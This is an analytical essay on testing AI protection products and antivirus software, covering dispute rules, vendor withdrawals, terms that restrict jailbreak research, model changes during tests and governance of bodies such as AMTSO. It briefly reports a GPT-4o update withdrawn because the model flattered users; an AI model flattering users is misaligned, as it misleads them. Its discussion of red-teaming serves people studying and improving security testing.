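SecureIQLab adopted the AMTSO protocol for its 2026 test of AI protection products. It considered 18 products, including Google's Model Armor, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and the platform from HiddenLayer, which reviewed prompt injection collections. Of the test's 32 scenarios, eight cover what users send to a model, 13 cover what the model sends back and three cover the documents it retrieves. The remaining eight are the false positive tests described earlier. SecureIQLab left out products that protect only agents.

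The laboratory says that it funds the test itself and that no vendor commissioned it. Like AV-Comparatives, it sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy, so the laboratory earns more when more vendors score well.

SecureIQLab's rules on settings would have helped in the Falcon case. SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended defaults, runs a short trial to confirm that the product intercepts messages and blocks obvious attacks, and asks vendors for feedback on the configuration before the main test. However, the plan also calls for switching on all generally available protections relevant to the test, which can conflict with using the defaults. If a vendor ships a filter switched off, it is unclear whether testers should turn it on. Disputes about settings are among the most likely, so the plan ought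 to give one of these rules priority.

A vendor can ask to withdraw on only three grounds: the product is outside the scope of the test, it isn't yet generally available, or publishing its results wouldn't serve the public interest. SecureIQLab decides whether the request is valid. If the vendor leaves before the configuration stage is complete, the report lists it as "Participant, not tested". If it leaves later, the label is "Tested, not published". Readers can see that a vendor withdrew, which most reports don't show.

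However, vendors can make these requests until the dispute period ends, when they have already seen their scores. The first two grounds are matters of fact that the laboratory could settle before testing. The third is vague enough to cover almost anything, and a vendor with a bad score has a strong incentive to use it. SecureIQLab could fix this by publishing its reason whenever it accepts such a request.

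SecureIQLab gives vendors two weeks after they receive their results to submit disputes with evidence. It retests only where it confirms a configuration error, applies any scoring change to every product, and makes the final decision. It also says it will not modify results after the final report. That protects it from continued lobbying, but NSS Labs admitted its mistake two years after publication. A laboratory can close ordinary disputes, but it still needs a way to correct published scores.

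SecureIQLab planned to start its AI security test on 18 May, begin handling disputes on 22 June and publish on 20 July 2026. On 17 July, AMTSO mentioned "a backlog of overdue tests" without naming them. AMTSO's newsletter of 4 September listed ten newly issued compliance reports and one test open for second comments, but the AI test was not among them. The newsletter did announce the results of a SecureIQLab test of cloud firewalls, so the AI results were probably at least six weeks late. The plan allows for delays, for example to give vendors time to fix newly found vulnerabilities, but results for AI products age quickly. By September, a May test would have described software that many vendors had since updated.

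The plan also has a smaller error at the end, where the signed pledge to follow AMTSO's standard carries the number of a different test, TP158. AMTSO registered this one as TP193. Somebody probably copied the page from an earlier plan. The error does no harm, but it is a reminder that a pledge is easy to sign and that the laboratory's conduct matters more.

### When vendors stay away

NSS Labs could test Falcon against CrowdStrike's wishes because a third party could buy the product. Other tests depend on the vendor's cooperation. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs yearly ATT&CK Evaluations in which its staff imitate the methods of known hacking groups and record what each product detects at each step. Vendors volunteer, pay a fee and help to install their products.

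Three of the largest vendors stayed out of the 2025 round. Microsoft announced its decision in June 2025, saying it wanted to put its resources into its own security programme and new product features. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, similarly saying they wanted their engineers to work on customers' needs. Eleven vendors, including CrowdStrike, took part, compared with 19 the year before.

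The three companies' explanations are plausible, because preparing for such an evaluation can occupy a team of engineers for months, but a vendor that expected a bad result would probably say the same. All three had advertised strong results from the 2024 round, however, so their absence is poor evidence that their products had become worse. They may have stayed out because the evaluation was no longer very useful to them. MITRE does not rank products, and many vendors claim a perfect score from the same data by choosing what to count, so another claim of "100%" attracts few customers.

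Withdrawals still harm readers, because the remaining results no longer describe the market. Suppose 18 products stop between 60% and 94% of attacks, with scores spaced two points apart. The average is 77%. If the vendors of the five weakest products withdraw, the average rises to 82%, and a product that stops 70% of attacks falls from sixth-worst to last without having changed, which gives its vendor a reason to withdraw the next year.

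The tester can't stop vendors from refusing to take part in a voluntary test, but it can publish the names of everyone it invited and note when each refused. A refusal after the vendor has seen its score is much more suspicious than one before testing, which may be about money or staff. If the product is on public sale, the tester can also buy it, as NSS Labs did, and that possibility gives vendors a reason to cooperate.

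### Testing AI models without permission

Contract terms that forbid comparisons are older than the antivirus disputes. In 1983 the computer scientist David DeWitt published a database benchmark in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then added a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results, and other software companies copied it. Amazon's terms for its cloud services are milder, allowing customers to publish comparisons if they include enough information for others to repeat them and let Amazon test the customers' own products in return.

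The terms of use for AI models create a different difficulty. OpenAI's, for instance, forbid users to bypass its protective measures or safety mitigations. Read literally, this bans every jailbreak test, including one by a university that reports its findings to OpenAI. OpenAI also forbids using a model's output to develop competing models, so a laboratory that trains an attack program on the model's answers has to consider whether that counts as competing. Developers have good reasons for such terms, because they need to be able to remove people who are trying to misuse a model, and testers send much the same messages as those people.

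A developer can usually stop a test without going to court by suspending the tester's account. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the AI critic Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen's account, then banned the new one he opened to continue the work. NSS Labs got around CrowdStrike's refusal by going through a customer, but this works less well with a hosted model, because the developer runs it on its own servers and sees every request. CrowdStrike used that kind of control when it disconnected Falcon. A developer loses this control only if the model's weights are downloadable and the tester already has a copy.

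*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments that developers could make. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules for reporting their findings. A technical safe harbour protects those researchers' accounts from suspension. This is harder to provide because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. The paper suggests that developers let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or at least offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

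The legal safe harbour does little without the technical one, because a tester who knows that OpenAI won't sue still can't finish a test on a closed account. American law is unlikely to solve this problem soon. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the researchers' problems came from companies' terms and account bans, not from that law. The Consumer Review Fairness Act may help some reviewers, but the Delaware court cited it only in support of the public interest, not to strike down CrowdStrike's terms.

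Vetting can also distort the test. If a developer knows which accounts belong to testers, it can give them a better-protected model, much as Qihoo supplied laboratories with a different configuration. An outside body could avoid this by holding the list of testers and revealing a tester's name only when the developer suspends that tester's account. The developer could then restore the account, and the tester would know that the results collected before the suspension came from the ordinary service. The tester would need a new account for further testing, because the developer could now identify the old one.

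Developers invite some outsiders to test models before release, often with more access than customers get, and these tests produce information that nobody could get from a public account. The arrangement also gives the developer the kind of veto that the court refused CrowdStrike, since a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite its writers again. An invited tester should therefore settle beforehand whether the developer may see the report early, whether it may remove anything except security details, and whether the tester may say publicly that the developer did either.

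### Models that change during a test

Antivirus products update themselves several times a day, and AMTSO asks testers to state how they will deal with that. Hosted AI models change less often, but the changes can be much larger. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that, under the same jailbreak, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 78% of the harmful questions directly and the June version 31%. Testers could choose between those versions because they had dated names, but developers also change models without changing the name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and started to withdraw the update three days later because the model had begun to flatter its users.

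SecureIQLab scheduled five weeks between the start of testing and the start of disputes. It does not name the models behind its test applications or say what it will do if one of them changes. Suppose a laboratory tests one protection product in the first week, when 50% of injections succeed against the unprotected model, and another in the fourth week, after an update has reduced that rate to 20%. Each product stops 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The attack success rate is 20% for the first product and 8% for the second, although they are equally effective.

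Fixing the model version is the best solution, where the developer allows it. Otherwise, the tester can run each attack against every product within a short time before starting the next. An update then affects all products at the same point in the test. AMTSO gives a similar example for live malware, in which the tester exposes all products to each threat within two hours.

The tester can also repeat a fixed set of attacks on the unprotected model every day to detect changes. This set has to be fairly large. If the success rate falls from 50% to 40%, the standard error of the difference, treating runs as independent, is

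√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.4 × 0.6 / n)

where n is the number of runs each day. With 100 runs, the standard error is 7 points, so the tester could easily mistake the change for chance. With 1,000 runs, it is about 2 points, and the change is obvious. A tester who can't afford this should at least run the set at the beginning and the end.

Variation between runs also complicates disputes. An antivirus vendor can usually settle a disagreement by running the sample again. If an AI vendor reruns an attack that got past its product and the product blocks it ten times in a row, that isn't enough to show that the tester made a mistake or to overturn the result. An attack that gets through 20% of the time will still be blocked ten times in a row in about 11% of cases (0.8¹⁰).

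Retesting only the failures inflates every product's score. Suppose a tester runs 40 attacks once each, and each gets through half the time. About 20 get through. The vendor disputes all 20, the tester repeats them, and about 10 get through again. If the tester keeps the new results, the attack success rate drops from 50% to 25% with no change in the product. To avoid this, the tester can either keep the original results unless the vendor shows a specific fault in the test, or repeat all 40 attacks and combine the old and new results.

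Evidence matters more in AI security tests than it did with malware, because the record of a run may be the only proof that the attack ever worked. The tester therefore needs a complete record, but giving it to the vendor also reveals the attack. AMTSO wants testers to use only cases that vendors can examine themselves or get adequate evidence about. A tester with a secret test set can meet this standard by disclosing the failed cases and retiring them, or by letting an outside reviewer examine them on the vendor's behalf.

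### A checklist for disputes

The following procedure would suit a laboratory that tests AI protection products or models.

- Publish the rules before the test: who may dispute a result, by when, on what grounds and with what evidence. Make the procedure free to every vendor in the test.
- Invite every vendor to check its product's settings before testing begins, whether or not it has agreed to take part. Write down any setting that differs from the default.
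- Save the full input and output of each run, the agent's actions, the time, and the versions of the model and the product.
- Send all the vendors their failures on the same day, and stop using those cases as secret ones.
- Allow at least two weeks. Ask for evidence of a specific fault, such as a broken attack, a wrong setting or a grading error.
- Apply each correction to every product. If a retest is necessary, repeat successes as well as failures.
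- Check a random sample of the results that nobody disputed.
- Let someone outside the testing team decide the cases that remain, and publish the number of disputes each vendor made and won.
- Print the vendor's reply next to its result, but don't let the vendor delay or block publication.
- Name the vendors that refused or withdrew, and state whether they had already seen their scores.
- Correct mistakes found after publication with a dated notice, and leave the original figure visible beside the new one.

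## Deciding who writes the standard

A laboratory can write its own rules for notice, settings and disputes, but buyers can compare results more easily if several laboratories follow the same ones. Antivirus vendors helped write the shared rules for testing their own products. Many people thought this was unfair, and one laboratory sued.

### From Reykjavik to AMTSO

Michael St. Neitzel, who worked for the vendor FRISK, came up with the idea for the 2007 workshop in Reykjavik, where participants turned against the WildList. According to Abrams, who worked for ESET, St. Neitzel was fed up with bad tests. Researchers had been criticizing testers for years with little effect, and he wanted the two sides to work on the problem together. The certifier ICSA Labs sent nobody, but AV-Comparatives, AV-Test, Virus Bulletin and West Coast Labs all came, and Abrams praised them for entering the "lion's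 den at dinner time".

Nine months later, in February 2008, several vendors and testing organisations announced AMTSO. Seltzer listed several questions it would face. Should testers use new or typical computers? Should they keep a product's default settings? Does a product have to remove malware or only detect it? Should a laboratory publish bare numbers or say which results are good enough? Seltzer could argue either side of any of them. That is a good reason for a shared standard, because two competent laboratories can make different choices and produce results that nobody can compare.

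AMTSO adopted its first bylaws on 29 April 2008, as a non-profit company in California. Its charter tasked it with hosting discussions, developing standards and good practice, educating people about testing, and providing tools. By May 2011 it had approved 11 documents, including the early guidance on validating samples, running live malware and testing whole products.

### The charge of vendor control

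Critics said from the start that vendors were judging their own tests. *Daze of Whine and Neuroses (But Testing Is Fine)* (Harley and Bridwell, 2011) reports that some testers called colleagues who cooperated with AMTSO "the vendors' pets". Others suspected that vendors wanted standards that favoured the technology they already sold.

Bridwell, like Harley, worked for a vendor (AVG), so neither was neutral. They reply that a vendor that complained alone about a test was usually dismissed as a bad loser. They also point out that a better test doesn't necessarily improve any particular vendor's ranking, and they reject the assumption that testers are better than vendors at collecting and choosing samples.

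Testers should consult vendors, who receive malware from millions of customers' computers, because a laboratory that ignored them would know less about current attacks. But that isn't a reason to give vendors a vote on the rules, let alone most of the votes. The WildList also depended on vendors' knowledge, and vendors could leave out viruses that their products missed.

Rival vendors compete over rankings, but they share an interest in tests that give all of them high scores. Suppose ten products stop between 60% and 80% of attacks in a surprise test, and between 94% and 98% when their vendors have a month's notice. The ranking may be the same in both tests, but all ten vendors can advertise a higher score after the second.

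Harley and Bridwell admit that the arrangement caused friction. They warn vendors not to use AMTSO's procedures to bully testers into giving them special treatment, and they warn testers not to block sensible advice because old methods are more convenient. They wanted AMTSO to coordinate testing rather than enforce rules. In their view, testing had improved since 2008, though they accept that some of the improvement would have happened without AMTSO.

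### NSS Labs' antitrust suit

In May 2018 AMTSO adopted its testing standard, which requires a tester to give vendors a test plan in advance. NSS Labs, a member of AMTSO, refused to follow it. On 18 September NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. CrowdStrike had already sued NSS Labs over the Falcon test. NSS Labs dropped CrowdStrike from the antitrust suit in 2019.

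*Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises NSS Labs' allegations. The company said that CrowdStrike's chief technology officer organised a meeting of vendors in San Francisco in February 2017, where the vendors agreed that AMTSO would adopt a standard and that they would refuse to deal with any laboratory that didn't follow it. NSS Labs also said that the vendors had agreed to use licence terms that prevented comparative tests. According to the complaint, Mark Kennedy of Symantec emailed AMTSO's members on 19 May 2018 to say that Symantec would require the standard for every test it commissioned and would not deal with laboratories that rejected it. Other vendors allegedly made the same announcement two days later.

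A vendor acting alone can usually choose which laboratories to hire. The case therefore depended on whether competing vendors had agreed to act together and whether that agreement harmed competition.

NSS Labs objected to the standard itself, arguing in its complaint that advance notice would let vendors prepare for the test, or "cheat". But the test plan can leave out the samples, so that a vendor reading it can't add detection for particular files. The vendor might still put more effort that month into whatever the test will cover.

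AMTSO replied that it had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members. It sold no security products and hired no laboratories, so it could not have withheld business from NSS Labs.

AMTSO also relied on a 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves ("per se"). They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show real harm in a defined market. NSS Labs made both kinds of claim. The 2004 law requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a standards organisation's work on standards, but only if the organisation's procedures provide openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus.

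### The Justice Department's intervention

On 26 June 2019, four weeks after the hearing, the US Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), urging the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for this protection.

The department focused on balance of interests, which it considered essential to the other requirements. Openness and a right of appeal do little to help a minority if one group can win every vote. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department thought AMTSO should have to prove that its procedures were nevertheless balanced, since AMTSO knew them best. It did not conclude that AMTSO was unbalanced, and it took no position on the other four requirements.

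*Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by AMTSO's own lawyers at Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt, presents the other side. It argues that the law gives a standards organisation little benefit if the organisation must prove its case at trial before using it. This is reasonable, because many such organisations have small budgets and volunteer directors, and a long lawsuit could ruin one even if it eventually won. But the department's concern is also reasonable, because a group of competitors could otherwise get the protection by calling itself a standards organisation.

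### The dismissal and what it left undecided

On 13 August 2019 the court found several gaps in NSS Labs' complaint and dismissed all the claims, but allowed the company to amend them. At this stage, a court assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

The complaint contained nothing to show that ESET or AMTSO had joined a boycott. ESET had voted against the standard. NSS Labs' lawyer said this was because ESET wanted stricter rules, but the complaint didn't include that explanation. Symantec had not contested the conspiracy allegations in its motion, so the court did not rule on whether they were sufficient against Symantec.

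The per se claims failed because the standard included a plausible rationale, that communication between testers and vendors would make tests fairer. The rule-of-reason claims failed because NSS Labs had not properly defined the markets or shown that the vendors had power in them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1% or 100% of the vendors that might hire NSS Labs. NSS Labs had also said it was still testing without giving notice, which made it hard to argue that the standard itself had harmed the company.

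Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt write that the court found the standard "facially pro-competitive", but the court said only that the justification was plausible on its face. The lawyers do make clear that the case was not over.

NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss that one too. NSS Labs withdrew the case on 3 December. Each side's explanation for the withdrawal suits its own interests, though both may be true. Wilson Sonsini, which represented Symantec, presents the withdrawal as a response to its motion and notes that NSS Labs' reply was due the next day. NSS Labs (2019) instead credited AMTSO with becoming "more fair and balanced in its structure" and said vendors had begun to work better with laboratories.

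NSS Labs withdrew "without prejudice", so it could sue again. No court ruled on the amended complaint or held a trial, so it remains undecided whether the vendors agreed to boycott NSS Labs, whether a boycott would have harmed competition, and whether advance notice helps vendors cheat. The court also declined to decide whether AMTSO qualified for the 2004 law's protection, though it thought the facts might be in dispute.

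### How vendors can outvote every tester

The US Department of Justice observed that even a high voting threshold doesn't produce consensus if one group has enough votes to reach it alone. The department used a 70% threshold as its example, but that was not AMTSO's rule.

Suppose an organisation has 80 vendors and 20 testers, and everybody votes. If all the vendors support a rule and all the testers oppose it, the rule passes with 80% of the vote. It still passes, with 70%, if ten vendors side with the testers.

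Raising the threshold is a poor solution. At 85%, the vendors would need at least five testers to pass a rule, but any 16 members could block one. This means 16 vendors could defeat a proposal that every tester and the other 64 vendors wanted. Separate votes work better, as three proposals show.

| Vendors in favour (of 80) | Testers in favour (of 20) | 70% of all members | Majority of each group |
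|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | Passes with 80% | Fails |
| 50 | 15 | Fails with 65% | Passes |
| 65 | 12 | Passes with 77% | Passes |

AMTSO's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2023) now require testers and non-testers to vote separately on a testing standard or guideline, which needs the support of 50% of the voters in each group. A member counts as a tester if it earns more than half its revenue from testing or from selling test reports. Each group also elects four directors. The members approved changes to the bylaws in May 2019, May 2020 and January 2023, but the combined text doesn't show which of them introduced the separate votes. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, or AMTSO may have been planning it already.

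Testers are still a small minority in AMTSO. In March 2025 it listed 62 member organisations, of which 11 were testers. The other 51 made up 82% of the membership, enough to pass any proposal if a vote needed only 70% approval. The list didn't include AV-Comparatives, one of the best-known laboratories, or two of the vendors that NSS Labs had sued, CrowdStrike and ESET.

AMTSO says that all its major decisions require the testers' approval. The bylaws support this for testing standards, but very few testers need to approve. At least half of the testers and half of the non-testers must be represented at the vote. For the 11 testers, that means six, and the 50% approval rule, read literally, is satisfied if three of those six vote in favour. For the 51 non-testers, the minimum is 13 votes out of 26. Sixteen of the 62 members could therefore adopt a standard. Six testers could also prevent a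 vote by staying away.

AMTSO's testers and non-testers vote separately, but buyers have no voting group of their own. A company that only uses security products can join, but it votes with the non-testers, most of whom are vendors. Individual members can't vote, though they can serve as directors. Vendors and laboratories both gain when vendors pay laboratories for feedback and logos, so neither group has much reason to restrict those payments.

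The bylaws give members no right to appeal a standard. They provide a hearing only for a member facing suspension or expulsion, and the three people who hear the case come from the same board that proposed the punishment.

### Who wrote the guidelines on AI agents

The AI Security Working Group, AMTSO's newest, wrote the guidelines on agentic security products in a few months. The draft of 18 June 2026 names 14 contributors, not counting two administrators.

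| Type of contributor | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | 6 | Gen Digital (3), Avira, F-Secure, OPSWAT |
| Testing laboratories | 6 | Artifact Security (3), AV-TEST, AVLab, SecureIQLab |
| Security service company | 1 | Venak Security |
| Individual member | 1 | Jamz Yaneza |

Vendors and laboratories are equally represented on the list, but two businesses supplied seven of the 14 names. Gen Digital owns Avira, so four of the six vendor contributors work for one group of companies. Half of the laboratory contributors come from Artifact Security, including Stefan Dumitrascu, AMTSO's president. AMTSO limits companies under common control to 25% of the votes on its board, but this limit doesn't apply to working groups.

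Venak Security is hard to classify because it sells security services and, according to AMTSO (2026), was also preparing a public test. Yaneza comes closest to being a customer. AMTSO described him in 2025 as an engineer at GM Financial, which lends money to car buyers.

None of the 14 works for a company known mainly for developing AI models. Microsoft, which does develop them, belongs to AMTSO but isn't on the list. The absence of model developers may explain some of the draft's limits, such as the exclusion of a model's own jailbreak resistance, but AMTSO may also have left that out to keep the first version manageable. Their absence still matters because they know when a model is about to change, and only they can keep an old version of a hosted model available for a retest. They also employ some of the best attackers, as the study that broke 12 defences showed.

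AMTSO opened the draft to public review and planned to approach experts outside its membership. AMTSO (2026) reported that members were already running trial tests during the review. These trials are useful if they expose mistakes in the draft, but a laboratory that has already built a test has a reason to resist changes that would make it start again.

AMTSO adopted the guidelines on 2 September, 76 days after the date on the draft. The 14 names come from the draft, so they don't show who influenced the final version.

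### MLCommons, NIST and the European bodies

MLCommons, which publishes the jailbreak benchmark, includes model developers, which AMTSO's group lacked. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were among its founding members in 2020, along with chip makers and university researchers. Their membership gives it more knowledge of models, but some members now have an interest in how their own models score. MLCommons did not name the models in its first jailbreak results, and whatever the reason, this spared their developers an embarrassing comparison.

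NIST, the US standards agency, has no members to satisfy. Its staff write guidance, publish drafts and decide how to handle the comments. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and works on standards for AI agents. As the US AI Safety Institute, it extended the AgentDojo test suite. In June 2025 the government renamed it and told it to act as the industry's main contact for testing. NIST doesn't sell protection products or depend on vendors' fees, but it does depend on the government's priorities, which can change after an election. CAISI has also relied on voluntary agreements with developers to test their models before release.

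Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee that is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The members are national standards bodies, which send experts, many of them from companies. Larger countries have more votes. Using the standards is voluntary, but once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, the authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company that uses another method has to show for itself that the method meets those requirements.

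The EU has also had to deal with unequal voting power. A third organisation, ETSI, lets companies join directly and gives larger ones more votes. The Commission feared that foreign companies could control standards it had asked ETSI to write. Since 2022, EU law has reserved the main decisions on such standards for national standards bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area.

| | AMTSO | MLCommons | NIST and CAISI | CEN and CENELEC |
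|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Security vendors, laboratories, some individuals | AI developers, chip makers, researchers | Government staff, with outside comments | National standards bodies and their experts |
| Main funding | Members' fees | Members' fees | US government | National bodies, with some EU money |
| Decisions | Separate votes by testers and non-testers | Working groups seek consensus | NIST decides | Votes weighted by country |
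| Objections to a standard | Comments on drafts | Comments to the working group | Comments on drafts | Appeals by national bodies, formal objections by governments |
| Use | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Voluntary, with a legal advantage |

The four differ more than the last row suggests. A voluntary standard can become almost compulsory when a powerful customer or platform insists on it. Symantec's alleged email would have had this effect on any laboratory that needed the company's business. VirusTotal's 2016 rule for new scanners put similar pressure on vendors. The more companies make such demands, the more it matters who voted on the standard and whether anyone can appeal.

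### A laboratory's framework with vendors' support

A single laboratory can also propose a standard. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that NSS Labs published a white paper on testing AI guardrails in March 2026, with support from F5, Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft. NSS Labs recommends independent tests of how well guardrails detect attacks in a system's inputs, control the data that leaves it, and protect agents. It also argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests.

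All three supporters sell guardrails, so they benefit if buyers accept that argument, as does a laboratory that sells tests. A Microsoft representative called the guidance "vendor-agnostic". It may well be, since three competitors are unlikely to agree on a framework that favours one of them. But they could easily agree on one that suits large cloud companies better than small vendors, or that gives little weight to a weakness all three products share.

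NSS Labs had accused vendors of using AMTSO to control the tests of their own products, so its choice of partners is surprising. But the original company closed in October 2020 and the name returned later, so the white paper may not reflect the views of those who sued. Knowles describes the companies' support mainly as expertise. NSS Labs could settle most doubts by publishing who wrote each part, who paid, and which of the vendors' suggestions it rejected.

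### The US commitments on auditors

The American government has asked AI developers to accept outside checks before there is an agreed standard for those checks. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, "What's In A Name?", November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

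Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor who starts in December may have to work for a month without the minimum standards, or use whatever standard the company prefers. If the final standards are stricter, the auditor will have to repeat part of the work.

Checking a developer's internal controls also doesn't show whether its model resists attacks. An auditor can confirm that two managers signed off on a release, as a control might require, but the model may still be easy to jailbreak. AMTSO's compliance reports have the same limit.

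The companies hire the auditors, much as vendors pay laboratories. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. The minimum standards could reduce this risk by requiring a fixed term of several years, so that a company can't dismiss an auditor after a critical report. They could also require publication of at least a summary of each report.

### Industry, government or both

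The best argument for leaving standards to industry is speed. AMTSO went from a draft to adopted guidelines in 11 weeks, while the European committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. A standard for AI agents that takes three years to write may describe products nobody uses any more. People who build and attack these systems also notice practical problems that officials would miss. And if the standard is bad, laboratories can ignore it, as NSS Labs did.

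A quick decision among people with similar interests isn't a consensus. Buyers rarely have the time or expertise to attend working groups, and the people an attack may harm, such as customers whose data an agent leaks, are even less likely to attend. An industry body also can't force a vendor to give a tester access.

Governments can pay for expensive adaptive tests without selling logos to the companies they test. They can require access by law, and they answer to voters as well as to the industry. But they also want their own countries' AI companies to succeed, and they buy AI products themselves. Their standards apply only within their borders unless other countries adopt them. A government agency that relies on voluntary access, as CAISI has, may be reluctant to publish a result that would make a developer withdraw.

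A mixed body could combine industry's knowledge with public oversight by dividing the work. Vendors and developers would supply attacks and comment on methods. Laboratories would design and run the tests. A public agency would fund participation by buyers and independent researchers, and appoint the people who hear appeals. The EU already funds groups that represent consumers and workers in standards committees, although these groups have no vote on the final standard.

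Giving every group a veto would make such a body slow. If each group has an independent 80% chance of approving a proposal, two groups will both approve it 64% of the time, but four will all approve it only 41% of the time. A milder rule would require a majority of all members and let a group block a proposal only if at least two thirds of its members opposed it. In the earlier example, the 20 testers could still stop a rule they all opposed, but 11 of them couldn't.

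The body would also have to decide which group each company belongs to, and AMTSO's revenue test wouldn't work well. Microsoft sells antivirus software and guardrails, develops AI models and buys security products for its own staff, so it could claim a place among the vendors, the developers or the buyers. A rule based on its largest source of revenue might not place it in any of these groups. It would be simpler to give each company and its subsidiaries one shared vote, and to bar any company that sells the products under test from the laboratories' and buyers' groups.
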